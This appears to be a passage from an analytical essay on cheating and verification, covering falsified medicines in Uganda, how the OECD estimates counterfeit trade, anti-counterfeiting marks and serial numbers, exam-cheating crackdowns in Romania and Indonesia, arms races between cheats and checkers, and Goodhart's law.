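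Counterfeit medicine brings its buyers no prestige, and a patient who mistakes it for the real thing may die. The World Health Organization calls a medicine *falsified* if someone has deliberately misrepresented its identity, contents or source, and *substandard* if it comes from an authorised maker but fails to meet its quality standards. In 2022, cough syrups contaminated with toxic industrial chemicals killed children in Gambia and Indonesia. The syrups came from real manufacturers using their own names, so they were substandard rather than counterfeit, and checking for a genuine brand mark would not have protected buyers.

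In a 2017 review, the World Health Organization estimated that 10.5 percent of medicines in low- and middle-income countries were substandard or falsified. The estimate combines many surveys of tested samples, some of which may have focused on suspicious sellers, and it does not show how many of the failures were deliberate. A model published at the same time estimated that bad antimalarial drugs could cause 116,000 extra deaths a year in sub-Saharan Africa, plausibly between 64,000 and 158,000. Nobody can count these deaths directly, because a malaria death after taking a useless tablet looks much like one after no treatment.

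Patients also learn slowly from experience. The University of Zurich's *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad* (2021) describes antimalarial medicine as an *experience good*, the economists' term for a product whose quality and benefit buyers can't observe before they pay. Even afterwards, the evidence is ambiguous, because some people recover without treatment and some die despite it.

### A trusted seller in Uganda

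Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2022), in *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad*, tested whether one honest seller could improve a market for antimalarial medicine. In an early account of the research, Svensson and colleagues reported sending covert shoppers to buy the drugs in local markets in Uganda. They checked the drugs with Raman spectroscopy, which shines a laser on a tablet and examines the scattered light for signs of its chemical make-up, and found that 37 percent of the outlets sold fakes. "Fake" here includes substandard drugs as well as counterfeits, so the shopkeepers may not have known they were selling them.

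The researchers then randomly chose where a non-governmental organization would begin selling authentic medicine below the market price. Because the choice was random, later differences between existing shops in those places and existing shops elsewhere should be due to the new seller's arrival.

According to early results from the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, fake drug sales fell by 20 percentage points. If the starting figure was close to the 37 percent found in the survey, they fell by about half. Prices were 18 percent lower, and people used 39 percent more antimalarial medicine. In a 2016 draft, Björkman-Nyqvist and colleagues attributed the improvement to existing shops, some of which had sold poor medicine and closed, while others switched to better medicine.

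The new seller offered both better quality and a lower price, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. A shop selling fakes might have closed only because it could not compete on price. But price competition alone would not give the surviving shops a reason to stock better drugs, which suggests that customers had begun to compare results.

The improvement was smaller in villages where many people had false beliefs about the cause of malaria. One possible reason is that they mistook other fevers for malaria. Suppose genuine medicine cures 90 percent of malaria cases, and 50 percent of patients recover after taking a fake. A customer thinks there is a 37 percent chance that a shop sells fakes. If he takes its medicine for malaria and recovers, he should lower that figure to

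(0.37 × 0.5) / (0.37 × 0.5 + 0.63 × 0.9) ≈ 25 percent.

But if half of the fevers he treats are not malaria and pass without treatment, recovery is weaker evidence, and the figure should fall only to 32 percent. A customer who believes every fever is malaria will therefore trust the shop too much. He will also see fewer failures, because fake medicine will appear to work three times out of four. A shopkeeper with such customers has less to lose by selling fakes and less to gain from matching an honest rival.

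## How counterfeits are counted and checked

Customs officers can count only the counterfeits they seize, so any total is an estimate. The best-known one comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers trademarks for the European Union. Their *Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025* (2025) put international trade in fakes at up to $467 billion in 2021, or 2.3 percent of world imports. This figure covers only physical goods that cross a border, so it leaves out illegal downloads and copies made and sold within one country.

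The estimate for counterfeit imports into the EU was $117 billion (€98.9 billion), or 4.7 percent of all EU imports. News reports sometimes confuse the two currencies. MLex's *Global trade in counterfeits topped $467 billion in 2021* (2025), for example, gave the EU figure as $99 billion.

### From seizures to a ceiling

The calculation starts with almost 297,000 records of customs seizures from 2020 and 2021. Researchers divide each product's share of the value seized by its share of imports to get its "counterfeiting factor." In an invented example, shoes make up 20 percent of the value seized but 2 percent of imports, so their factor is 10. Machinery makes up 5 percent of the value seized and 20 percent of imports, so its factor is 0.25.

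These factors may exaggerate the difference, because some fakes are easier to spot than others. The researchers therefore replace each factor with ln(factor + 1). This narrows the gap, with shoes at 2.40 and machinery at 0.22. They then fit a bell curve, cut off at zero, to the results for all products. A product's score is the share of the area under the curve that lies below its result. If the curve is centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.7, shoes score 0.99 and machinery 0.09.

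Countries of origin get scores in the same way as products. Multiplying a product's score by a country's gives the relative risk of counterfeiting. Suppose shoes score 1 and machinery scores 0.1, while country A scores 1 and country B scores 0.2. Shoes from B (1 × 0.2 = 0.2) are then twice as risky as machinery from A (0.1 × 1 = 0.1).

None of this shows how many shoes are fake. A score of 1 could mean half of all shipments or one in a thousand. To turn relative risk into money, the researchers need an actual rate for at least one combination of product and country, and it has to come from something other than seizures. They use 27 percent for shoes from China, which are at the top of the scale. The ceiling for any other flow of goods is then

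27% × product score × country score × value of imports.

| Imports | Value | Relative risk | Highest assumed share of fakes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes from A | $10 billion | 1 | 27% | $2.70 billion |
| Shoes from B | $10 billion | 0.2 | 5.4% | $0.54 billion |
| Machinery from A | $50 billion | 0.1 | 2.7% | $1.35 billion |
| Machinery from B | $150 billion | 0.02 | 0.54% | $0.81 billion |

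The total is $5.4 billion, or about 2.5 percent of these imports. Machinery accounts for 40 percent of that total, despite its low scores, because so much machinery is traded.

Electrical machinery and electronics scored 0.59 in 2020–21 and China scored 0.996, so the formula allows for about 16 percent of these goods from China to be fake. It gives the same figure for Lebanon, which has the maximum score for goods in general but scores only 0.04 in a separate index for electronics alone. OECD/EUIPO acknowledged that multiplying the two scores ignores what each country specializes in, but accepted this to cover more products and countries.

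### Where officers look

Customs officers do not inspect goods at random. A customs official told the OECD researchers that large companies help officers find copies of their products, which may leave fewer resources for finding copies of small companies' products. Fashion and luxury goods made up two-thirds of seizures between 2014 and 2016 but less than a quarter of the estimated value of the trade in fakes, according to Axios' *Quantifying the global counterfeiting industry* (2019).

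OECD/EUIPO's *Trade in Counterfeit and Pirated Goods* (2016) described other problems with the records. Some countries reported only what they found during special operations, which lasted a week or two and targeted particular products, such as medicines. Busy officers also sometimes recorded fake medicines as hazardous goods, so they did not count as counterfeits.

Taking logarithms reduces the effect of very high seizure rates, but low scores are still sensitive to where officers look. In the example, if a special operation doubled machinery's factor from 0.25 to 0.5 and nothing else changed, its score would rise from about 0.09 to 0.18. The ceiling would rise by roughly $2 billion even though no more fakes had arrived.

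The value of a seizure is also open to question, because American officials use the suggested retail price of the genuine product. In September 2026, *200 counterfeit Cartier watches worth $28 million seized in Chicago* (Viviani, 2026) reported a seizure valued at an average of $140,000 a watch. By comparison, an operation across Europe led by Frontex, the EU's border agency, seized counterfeit goods worth a little over €17 million in total.

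The method uses only each product's share of the value seized, so high valuations do not directly inflate the $467 billion. They do give luxury goods more weight, and watches made up 23 percent of the value seized worldwide in 2020–21. The final figure comes from applying the estimated shares to the import values that customs officials record, so it does not measure what the fakes would sell for. It also does not measure what genuine makers lost, because someone who buys a $60 copy of a $2,000 handbag might never have bought the original.

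### The 27 percent

The estimate rises and falls with the assumed maximum rate. If the rate for Chinese shoes were 10 percent instead of 27, the world total would be $173 billion.

The 27 percent figure comes from confidential interviews with customs officials for the 2016 edition. In the 2019 edition, the OECD explained that fakes had reached 27 percent of the shoes that some EU countries imported from China in some years, so the figure was not an average and applying it everywhere would give an upper limit. In the main text of the 2025 edition, the OECD leaves out this explanation and says that "approximately 27% of footwear shipments from China are counterfeit".

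The financial journalist Felix Salmon criticized the OECD's first report, which used even less evidence to put the trade at up to $200 billion in 2005. Its researchers thought a maximum rate of 5 percent might be reasonable, but chose 10 percent because they wanted an upper limit. This gave a total of $100 billion, which they doubled to allow for statistical uncertainty. Customs in 35 economies had reported seizing only $769 million of fakes.

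Salmon tried working upward from the seizures. He halved the $769 million because some countries had valued fakes as if they were genuine, then assumed that customs caught 8 percent of fakes, roughly the share of imports that American officers inspected. His total was

$385 million / 0.08 ≈ $4.8 billion.

Salmon's estimate is probably too low, because it treats 35 economies as the whole world and assumes that they all inspect as much as the United States does. It also assumes that officers' skill in choosing what to inspect makes up for the fakes they fail to recognize. But Salmon was right that the $200 billion estimate depended on a guess. His own guess, applied to the same seizures, gave a total about 40 times smaller.

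The OECD has since replaced the informal conversations behind the first maximum rate with structured interviews and focus groups. *How to update the picture?* reports that the OECD also stopped assuming a minimum level of counterfeiting and now uses only the value of seized goods to calculate risk. These changes improve the method, although outsiders cannot check confidential interviews.

| Edition | Year of the data | World ceiling | Share of world imports | Share of EU imports |
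|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2013 | $461 billion | 2.5% | 5% |
| 2019 | 2016 | $509 billion | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| 2021 | 2019 | $464 billion | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 2021 | $467 billion | 2.3% | 4.7% |

These figures may not show a real trend. Maritime Professional's *Fakes Make Up 3.3% of Global Trade* (2019) reported that the trade had "risen steadily", but Piotr Stryszowski, the 2019 edition's lead author, told Axios that a higher ceiling does not necessarily mean more counterfeiting. All four editions use the same 27 percent, so if the true rate for Chinese shoes had halved over the period, the method would not have detected it directly.

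Axios also noted that the estimate has no error bars or lower limit. The OECD researchers answer the charge of exaggeration by saying that their figure may be too low, because countries that do not check for fakes at their borders probably attract more of them. That is plausible, but if the figure may be too low, it is not strictly an upper limit.

A large figure helps companies that want more protection for their trademarks and agencies that want more staff to provide it. Salmon suspected that lobbying had influenced the first report but gave no evidence. Even without lobbying, people can easily mistake an upper limit for an estimate of the actual amount. The OECD's own 2025 press release left out the words "up to" and said that counterfeits "accounted for an estimated USD 467 billion".

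The estimate is most useful for showing which products and trade routes look risky. If 27 percent is close to the true peak, it also suggests that fakes make up at most a few percent of world trade, but it does not show the most likely share.

### Small parcels and separate labels

Counterfeiters have shifted to smaller shipments. Shipments of fewer than ten items rose from 61 percent of seizures in 2017–19 to 79 percent in 2020–21, and nearly half of seizures in the later period involved a single item. OECD/EUIPO attributed part of the shift to the growth of online shopping during the pandemic.

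One inspection can expose a container of 10,000 pairs of fake shoes. If the same shoes arrive in separate parcels, officers need 10,000 inspections to find them all. Even if officers could check the same share of parcels as of containers, the counterfeiter would face less risk of losing the whole shipment. With a 5 percent chance of seizure, a counterfeiter who ships one container loses either every pair or none, while one who ships 10,000 parcels would almost certainly lose about 500 pairs and sell the rest. In practice, officers have little information to help them choose which parcels to open. Senders describe the contents as "stuff" or "daily necessities", and many air cargo facilities lack the equipment to screen small parcels.

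Large shipments still matter, because mail accounted for 58 percent of seizures in 2020–21 but only 18 percent of the value seized. Sea freight accounted for 2 percent of seizures and 18 percent of the value. Its share of the value was down from 53 percent in 2017–19, while the share carried by road rose from 4 to 18 percent. Enforcement officials and companies also reported more smuggling along the Danube. Some of these changes may reflect closed borders during the pandemic, or a few very large seizures.

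Other counterfeiters import parts and finish the product near the buyer, which the OECD calls *localization*. A plain leather bag may infringe nobody's trademark until someone attaches the label. If the bag costs $20 to make and the label 50 cents, the counterfeiter loses very little of the investment when officers seize a parcel of labels. About 20 percent of seizures in 2020–21 involved packaging, labels or features meant to prove authenticity, such as holograms and QR codes.

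Localization also affects the estimate of trade in fakes, because a bag finished inside the EU may never be counted as a counterfeit import. The fall in the EU's figure from 5.8 to 4.7 percent could therefore mean that fewer people bought fakes, or that counterfeiters did more of the work inside the EU.

### Record seizures in Europe

In recent years, the number of items seized has varied widely. EU authorities stopped about 86 million fake items in 2022 (EUbusiness, *Fake items worth EUR 2bn stopped at EU borders last year*, 2023) and 152 million in 2023 (VATupdate, *EU seizes record 152 million fake items worth 3.4 billion EUR*, 2024). The number fell to 112 million in 2024, with an estimated retail value of €3.8 billion (European Commission, *European Union detains 112 million counterfeit items worth €3.8 billion in 2024*, 2025). In 2025 it rose to a record 196 million items, worth €6.3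 billion.

Nearly 30 percent of the counterfeit items seized in the EU in 2025 were CDs and DVDs, according to Закон і Бізнес's *В ЄС за рік вилучили рекордні 196 млн підробок* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the official report. Customs stopped about 42 million of the 196 million items at the border, and police and other authorities found the rest inside the EU. A few raids on warehouses full of discs could change the total considerably. The number of items stopped at the border roughly doubled from 2024, but their value rose by only about a third, from €1.5 billion to almost €2 billion.

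If fakes worth €98.9 billion enter the EU each year, customs officers catch at most about 2 percent of them by value, and possibly less, because the seizure figures use retail prices while the OECD estimate uses import values. This suggests either that border checks stop very little or that the true amount of counterfeit trade is far below the OECD's ceiling.

Online marketplaces also publish figures on counterfeits. Amazon reported seizing more than 15 million counterfeit items worldwide in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023. As with deleted reviews, the increase could mean that there were more fakes or that Amazon searched harder for them. Amazon also reported that brands had sent it 35 percent fewer valid infringement complaints than in 2020, even though it was selling more products. The drop in complaints is better evidence of improvement, but some brands may have started using Amazon's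 automatic tools instead of complaining.

### Holograms and hidden marks

Buyers and inspectors usually have to judge one item at a time. A hologram is cheap to add to a package, and a buyer can check it without equipment. Holograms are hard to copy exactly, but a counterfeiter only needs a copy good enough to fool someone who rarely sees the original. The holograms among the seized goods suggest that counterfeiters think copying them is worth trying.

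Hidden marks include tiny print, ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, and chemical tracers in packaging. They are harder to copy because the counterfeiter may not know they exist. But inspectors have to know where to look and may need a special device to read the mark, so hidden marks help customs officers and the manufacturer more than shoppers. Telling more people about a mark also makes a leak more likely.

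Both kinds of mark are usually on the label or packaging, so even a perfect mark shows only that the packaging is genuine. A counterfeiter can refill a real bottle or put a real label on a copy. To find out whether a tablet contains the right medicine, an inspector has to test the tablet, as the researchers in Uganda did with a laser.

### A serial number for every pack

Since 2019, most prescription medicines in the EU have had a barcode containing a unique serial number and a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the pack. The manufacturer records the number in a database. When pharmacists supply the medicine, they scan the barcode to check the number and mark it as used.

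Anyone with a camera can copy the barcode. The protection comes from the database, and how well it works depends on which numbers the counterfeiter prints and where the packs end up.

| A counterfeiter prints 1,000 packs with | What happens when pharmacists scan them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented numbers | The database rejects nearly all of them |
| The same genuine number | At most one pack passes |
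| 1,000 different genuine numbers | Each fake passes if its scan comes before that of the genuine pack |
| Any numbers, for sale on an illegal website | Nobody scans them |

EU rules require the chance of guessing a valid serial number on a medicine pack to be less than one in 10,000, so 1,000 invented numbers should produce fewer than 0.1 matches on average. Copied numbers are a more serious problem because, if a pharmacist scans the fake first, the patient gets it without any warning. The alert comes later, when someone scans the genuine pack, and it shows that two packs have the same number but not which one is real.

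An alert can also have an innocent cause, such as a manufacturer uploading its numbers late or a pharmacist scanning a pack twice. Suppose pharmacists scan a million packs, including 10 fakes that set off alerts, and errors set off alerts for 0.05 percent of the genuine packs. About 500 alerts will be false, or 98 percent of the total. Pharmacists who see only false alerts may stop taking alerts seriously.

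Manufacturers must pay for the EU database, and pharmacies need scanners and staff time. The United States chose a different system. A 2013 law requires a serial number on each package of most prescription drugs, and companies must pass on electronic records when they sell the packages to one another. Pharmacists must investigate suspicious packages, but they don't have to mark each number as used when they supply the medicine, so a copied number can go unnoticed if the package otherwise looks normal.

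Records can be false too. The drug company Gilead alleged in a lawsuit that distributors had sold American pharmacies fake HIV medicine with forged records of where it came from. Some of the bottles were genuine Gilead bottles refilled with other tablets, including an antipsychotic.

Amazon uses serial numbers for ordinary products through a programme called Transparency. A brand puts a unique code on each item, and Amazon checks the code before the item goes to a customer. This works best if the brand puts codes on everything it makes, since otherwise a missing code does not show that an item is fake. Amazon's check also does not protect someone who buys the product from a market stall.

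### Authenticating a handbag

Most second-hand luxury goods have no number that a buyer can check in this way, so resale companies rely on experts, who compare a bag's stitching, leather, metal parts and date codes with those of genuine bags. Some companies also use magnified photographs and software trained on genuine and fake materials. Both methods examine the bag itself, so a genuine label should not be enough for a copy to pass. The result is still a judgment about how closely the bag resembles known originals, and it may be wrong for a very good copy, a rare model, or a genuine bag repaired with new parts.

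Paying an expert to check an item makes sense for a $2,000 handbag but not for a $10 phone charger. Software makes each check cheaper, but someone has to keep collecting examples of new product models and new fakes.

If 50 of 1,000 bags are fake, and a check correctly classifies 98 percent of the fakes and 98 percent of the genuine bags, only one of the 932 bags that pass will be fake. But 28 percent of the rejected bags will be genuine, so owners of rejected bags have good reason to ask for a second opinion.

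Owners of fakes can ask for a second opinion too. If a seller submits the same copy to five companies, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of missing it, the chance that at least one will accept it is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent.

The true chance may be lower, because a flaw that one expert notices is often obvious to the others. Even when a check is correct, a buyer can keep the genuine bag and return a copy for a refund. Some resale sites therefore attach a tag to each bag they check and refuse returns if the buyer has removed the tag.

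## When cheating and checking escalate, and when they stop

A resale site may tag each handbag it has checked to stop buyers from returning copies in place of the originals. If those buyers learn to move the tag to a copy, and the site switches to a tag that breaks on removal, the two sides are in an *arms race*. People also use the phrase for almost any long-running cheating. The difference matters to whoever pays for checks, because a new check might end ordinary cheating for good but brings only temporary relief in an arms race.

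### A strict definition

*Arms races between and within species*, by the biologists Dawkins and Krebs, describes how an adaptation in predators can lead to a counter-adaptation in their prey. If each side keeps adapting to the other, the process may become a runaway escalation. By the same standard, cheats and checkers are in an arms race only if the cheats change their method in response to a check, and the checkers then change theirs in response to the new method.

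Chicago's teachers cheated steadily, altering answer sheets in much the same way year after year. If twice as many sellers buy reviews through Facebook groups, a site has twice as many fakes to remove, but neither side has changed its method. Cheats can also compete with each other. One seller buys 40 reviews, a rival buys 50, and the first goes up to 60. Dawkins and Krebs allowed for symmetric arms races like this, in which both sides try to do the same thing, but the rivalry can happen even if nobody checks the reviews.

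Dawkins and Krebs also pointed out that the side with more to lose may adapt faster. They called this the "life-dinner principle", because a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. Similarly, a supplier of fake reviews goes out of business if a site's filter catches them all, but the site loses only a little trust if the filter misses some.

### Why some cheating persists without a race

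In *The corruption of honest signalling*, Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford (1991) explained why cheating might settle at a steady level rather than escalate. They argued that biologists had overlooked the time, energy and danger involved in checking a signal. If the extra information from a thorough check isn't worth the effort and risk, an animal does better to rely on a sign that is easier to check but less reliable, which cheats can then copy.

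For example, a bird may learn that insects with yellow and black stripes taste foul, and stop trying them. An edible insect with the same stripes is then fairly safe. The bird could find these cheats by tasting every striped insect, but most would taste foul. If the edible ones become common, tasting striped insects yields food more often, so birds start doing it again and the stripes protect the cheats less. Dawkins and Guilford expected this to keep cheating stable at a low level, as long as enough striped insects are foul.

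A similar calculation applies to buyers. Suppose a shopper can pay $5 for a reliable check on a second-hand bag and would lose $100 by keeping a fake. If s is the share of bags that are fake, the check is worth paying for when

100s > 5, or s > 5 percent.

Shoppers stop checking when fewer than about 5 percent of goods are fake, which helps counterfeiters, and start again when the share rises above that, which hurts them. The share of fakes should therefore settle at around 5 percent. If a check cost $1, the share would settle at around 1 percent. A heavier fine for counterfeiters would not lower the share in this model, because shoppers would respond by checking less often. An exam board or customs service that commits itself to regular checks can do better than shoppers who each decide for themselves.

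### The proxy treadmill

Some arms races make a measure more elaborate without making it more informative. John and colleagues call this the *proxy treadmill*, a term they credit to Dakota McCoy and David Haig. People find an easier way to produce the proxy, so those who rely on it demand more of it or add new requirements. People can game the new requirements too, and the cycle starts again.

The original example comes from pregnancy. A mother's body uses a hormone as a sign that an embryo is healthy, and embryos evolved to produce a close imitation of it. Over several rounds, mothers seem to have evolved to require more of the hormone, and embryos to produce more of the imitation. Embryos now make the imitation in very large quantities and in a form that lasts longer in the blood.

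University admissions can work the same way. If schools give more top grades, a university may start asking about applicants' activities outside class, and applicants will take up activities so they can list them. If every applicant then lists twice as many activities and the university expects twice as many, the same people get in after twice the effort.

A measure that has stopped being useful can be hard to abandon. John and colleagues recount that Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation on its own. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up the policy. Keeping a poor measure may also take fewer resources than collecting better information.

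A list of requirements can grow for reasons other than a treadmill of cheating and checking. A university might add an interview, for example, because it cares about something that grades never measured. John and colleagues accept that some signals stay informative even as they inflate. Their examples make a good case that the treadmill is possible but do not show how common it is.

### When a check ends cheating and when it moves it

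Each way of cheating involves money, effort and an expected penalty. Most cheats use the method with the lowest total, so checkers usually start with that one. What happens next depends on the totals for the alternatives. The invented figures below give these totals for pupils who cannot pass an exam honestly.

| Way of cheating | Full cost | Net gain if a pass is worth $1,000 | Net gain if a pass is worth $5,000 |
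|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a class bribe to the supervisors | $50 | $950 | $4,950 |
| Private bribe to an examiner | $700 | $300 | $4,300 |
| Paying a stand-in to take the exam | $3,000 | −$2,000 | $2,000 |

If the authorities stop bribes to supervisors, both kinds of pupil switch to bribing an examiner. If they stop that too, the pupil with $1,000 at stake gives up, but the one with $5,000 at stake hires a stand-in. In general, a check ends cheating if the cheapest method still available costs more than the reward. Otherwise, cheaters switch to that method.

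A check that only moves cheating can still reduce it by raising the bribe each pupil has to pay. Suppose that the value of a pass is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 among 1,000 such pupils. About 950 of them would gain from paying $50 each towards a shared bribe, but only about 300 would gain from paying $700 each. The pupils who still cheat are those who value a pass most, provided they can afford the bribe.

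Moving to a method that already exists is not yet an arms race. Somebody has to devise new methods, and few pupils would do that for a single exam. A supplier can spread the expense over many clients. If a new trick costs D to develop and v to provide to each of n clients, who will each pay up to R, it is worth developing when

n(R − v) > D.

A hidden communication system that costs $100,000 to develop and $200 per client would need 125 clients paying $1,000 each to break even. Arms races are therefore more likely where cheats buy from specialists, as restaurants did from the fake-review supplier in Singapore.

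### Cameras in Romanian exam rooms

Romanian pupils need to pass the Baccalaureate, an exam at the end of high school, to go to university. In 2010, investigators found that teachers had distributed identical answers to groups of pupils, and the media called the test the "Xeroxed exam". Police searching one school found 56 envelopes containing money and pupils' names.

Classes often collected money before the exam to bribe the supervisors, who then ignored the cheating or helped with it. Richer families could also pay privately for better marks. In one case, prosecutors alleged that a principal had taken 7,000 lei (about €1,600) and passed it on to an examiner.

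In 2011, the government threatened corrupt teachers with dismissal and prison, and banned pupils caught cheating from retaking the exam for at least a year. It also asked counties to put cameras in exam centres. Twenty-five of the 42 counties did so that year, while the others said they lacked the money. Cameras became compulsory everywhere in 2012.

Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2017), in *Fighting Corruption in Education*, used this delay to separate the effect of the cameras from that of the threats, which applied to the whole country. At its simplest, their estimate is

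(change in scores with cameras) − (change in scores without cameras).

Their data covered 731,505 pupils who took the exam between 2009 and 2012. Counties without cameras in 2011 were poorer, so the researchers allowed for lasting differences between counties and for different trends in their scores.

The cameras lowered scores on the written Romanian exam by 0.21 standard deviations and the chance of passing the Baccalaureate by 9.5 percentage points. Scores also fell sharply in counties without cameras, and Borcan and colleagues attributed much of this fall to the threats. Scores did not fall on the oral Romanian exam, which covered the same topics but no longer counted towards the result, so a general decline in pupils' Romanian is an unlikely explanation.

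The overall pass rate dropped from 81.3 percent in 2009 to 48.2 percent in 2011. Better enforcement does not explain the whole drop, because in 2010 the ministry also removed some easy marks from the total. These included marks from an optional test, for which most pupils chose physical education and nearly always got full marks.

Neighbouring Moldova introduced threats a year before it made cameras compulsory. Its pass rate fell from above 90 percent to 88.3 percent with the threats, then to 68.3 percent with the cameras. This fits the earlier formula for when faking is worthwhile, in which a larger penalty makes little difference if the chance of detection is close to zero. However, Moldova's threats were also less believable than Romania's, because Romania had just put many teachers on trial.

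### Poor pupils and university places

Cameras reduced poor pupils' chance of passing by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points for other pupils. A similar gap in scores remained between poor and better-off pupils who had earned similar marks in middle school. Borcan and colleagues had expected the campaign to help poor pupils, who could not afford large bribes.

The most likely explanation is that when a class bribed the supervisors, everyone in the room benefited, including pupils who had paid nothing. Cameras stopped these bribes but could not detect a private payment to an examiner. Some teachers may have switched from class bribes to private ones, which poor families could not afford. The researchers could not rule this out, but they thought the loss of class bribes mattered more.

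At one elite university, cameras lowered the share of admitted students who were poor by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, and the fall was clearest among students with free places. The university admitted roughly the same number of people each year, so fewer poor students meant more places for others.

Borcan and colleagues concluded that corruption had hidden existing inequality. That seems right for scores, but they did not measure what poor families had spent on bribes, or whether their children had studied less because they expected to cheat.

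### Computer-based exams in Indonesia

Indonesian pupils took a national exam at the end of junior secondary school that largely decided which senior school they could attend. Pupils bought answer keys or got them from teachers, and teachers could correct pupils' answers before sending them off. The government tried to make copying harder by increasing the number of different test booklets in each room from two to five in 2011, then to 20 in 2013. Scores were lower in 2014 than in 2010, so this may have helped a little. But in 2015 the education ministry searched for suspicious answer patterns, much as Jacob and Levitt had done in Chicago, and flagged a third of schools.

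That year, the ministry began moving the exam onto computers. A server picked questions for each pupil from a bank of 30,000 per subject, so no two pupils in a room had the same test. It sent the answers straight to the ministry, so teachers never handled them. Forty schools took part in 2015, and 78 percent of schools did by 2019.

Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, compared schools that switched away from paper exams between 2017 and 2019 with schools still using paper in 2019. Average scores fell by 6.3 points out of 100, or 0.5 standard deviations, in the first year after a switch.

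Some pupils may have done worse only because they were not used to computers. To test this, the researchers predicted how far scores would have fallen under different conditions.

| Assumption | Predicted fall in scores |
|---|---|
| Schools as they were | 6.6 points |
| Schools without computer labs respond like schools with them | 5.8 points |
| Schools with suspicious answers respond like those without | 3.4 points |

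Removing the suspicious answers reduces the predicted fall by 3.2 points, four times as much as providing computer labs. The remaining 3.4 points could include cheating that the ministry's method missed.

The new computer exam also revealed a wider gap between rich and poor districts. Schools in the richest fifth of districts scored 6.2 points higher than those in the poorest fifth, compared with only 0.5 points on the paper exam. A government that used the old scores to decide where to send extra money could easily have missed the schools that needed it.

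### Whether pupils learned more

Pupils who can no longer cheat have a stronger reason to study. SMERU's *How Computers Helped Indonesia Move From a Cheating Culture* (2020), an early account of the research, reported that this was happening. In schools with computer labs, the estimated loss in test scores shrank from 8.9 points in the first year to 3.9 in the third.

By 2024, Berkhout and colleagues no longer thought that scores had recovered. Schools still using paper had also begun to cheat less as their neighbours switched to computers, perhaps because answer keys became harder to find or visiting supervisors became stricter. This made it misleading to compare the two groups. For example, if computer-based schools stay at 50 points while paper-based schools fall from 60 to 57, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7 without anybody learning more. The apparent recovery disappeared once the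 researchers corrected for this.

The study found no evidence that learning had improved within three years. That may be too short for teaching to change, but the study could not continue because the government abolished the exams in 2020.

Scores also did not climb back, as they would be expected to if schools had found a new way to cheat. Newspapers reported few cases of cheating on the computer-based exam, and the researchers inferred that cheaters had not found another method. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because the ministry's search for suspicious patterns did not work on the computer-based tests.

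The ministry's yearly cost of running the exam fell from about $9.2 million to $2.4 million, mainly because it no longer had to print and deliver papers. These figures exclude the cost of the computers, which schools had to own or borrow.

### A more valuable exam

Cheating has continued on Indonesia's university entrance exam, even though it is also computer-based. In May 2026, police in Surabaya arrested 14 people accused of running a cheating syndicate since 2017. According to Polri's *Surabaya Police Arrest 14 Suspects in Massive National University Exam Fraud* (2026), clients paid 500 to 700 million rupiah, roughly $30,000 to $40,000, for a place on a course such as medicine. Few families would pay that much for a place at a better senior school. The contrast fits the model, although the two exams differ in other ways.

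Nobody seems to know how common this cheating is. The news site VOI (2026) reported 38 cases that year, 27 involving stand-ins and 11 involving banned devices, and said there had been more in 2025. The news agency ANTARA (2026) put the number of participants who committed fraud at 2,640.

The entrance exam may be a true arms race. In 2025, the head of its oversight committee blamed constantly evolving technology for making cheating harder to detect (The Jakarta Post, *Organized cheating mars state university entrance exam*, 2025). In 2026, IPB University, one of the test centres, used metal detectors to look for hidden devices. The detectors are clearly a response to the devices, and cheats may have turned to the devices because the tests made answer keys useless. But stand-ins can sit any exam, so their use does not show that cheats were responding to the computerised tests.

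### Exams, reviews and counterfeits compared

| Case | Who controls the record | Cost of the next way of cheating | Who pays for checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exams | School staff, until an outside authority takes over | High for most pupils | Governments and schools | Cheating fell sharply after the strongest reforms |
| Reviews | The site, but outsiders write the reviews | Low, often little more than the product itself | Mainly the sites | Sellers found ways around checks |
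| Counterfeits | No single body for most goods | Often low, such as posting labels separately | Brands, customs services and some buyers | Counterfeiters changed methods, partly in response to checks |

Cheating on school exams has mostly persisted despite checks. Chicago counted erasures in the 1980s, yet teachers there were still altering answer sheets in the 1990s. Cheating fell sharply when authorities removed the opportunity, through central marking in New York and computer-based exams in Indonesia. Private bribes existed in Romania before cameras monitored the exams, so even if more families then turned to bribes, they would have been switching to an old method.

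The evidence of escalation is stronger for reviews. Sellers get around one check, Amazon's purchase label, by refunding reviewers, and researchers then developed a new check that can catch these sellers through the reviewers they share. There is no evidence yet that sellers have changed how they recruit reviewers in response. Machine-written reviews are weaker evidence of escalation, because sellers would want a cheaper way to write reviews even if no site filtered them.

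Counterfeiters have also adapted, by finishing goods near the buyer and posting them in small parcels. Both methods limit what they lose in a seizure, but that does not prove that seizures caused either change. The link between checks and evasion is clearer for medicines. Gilead alleges that sellers of fake HIV medicine forged the sales records meant to expose them. Regulators would complete the cycle of escalation if they now changed the checks in response to such forgeries.

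## Which of these failures Goodhart's law explains

Scores near the pass mark on New York's Regents exams were a poor guide to whether pupils had earned them. Scores elsewhere on the scale were still useful, and a pupil with 90 almost certainly knew more than a pupil with 40. The popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", does not allow for a measure that fails over only part of its range. John and colleagues defend a more modest claim and give reasons that can be checked against each case.

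### The general argument

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared plague paid residents for every dead rat. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead. They received thousands of tails, but people began to see live rats without tails, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders let their rats go and the rat population surged.

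The argument has four steps:

1. The officials could reward only what they could see. They had no way to keep counting the city's rats, and a count would not have shown who deserved the money.
2. Some acts raise the measure without serving the goal. Killing a rat produces a tail and removes a rat, but cutting the tail off a live rat only produces a tail.
3. A reward for the measure favours whatever produces it with the least effort, so people look for such acts and repeat those that work.
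4. The measure therefore comes under pressure to drift away from the goal.

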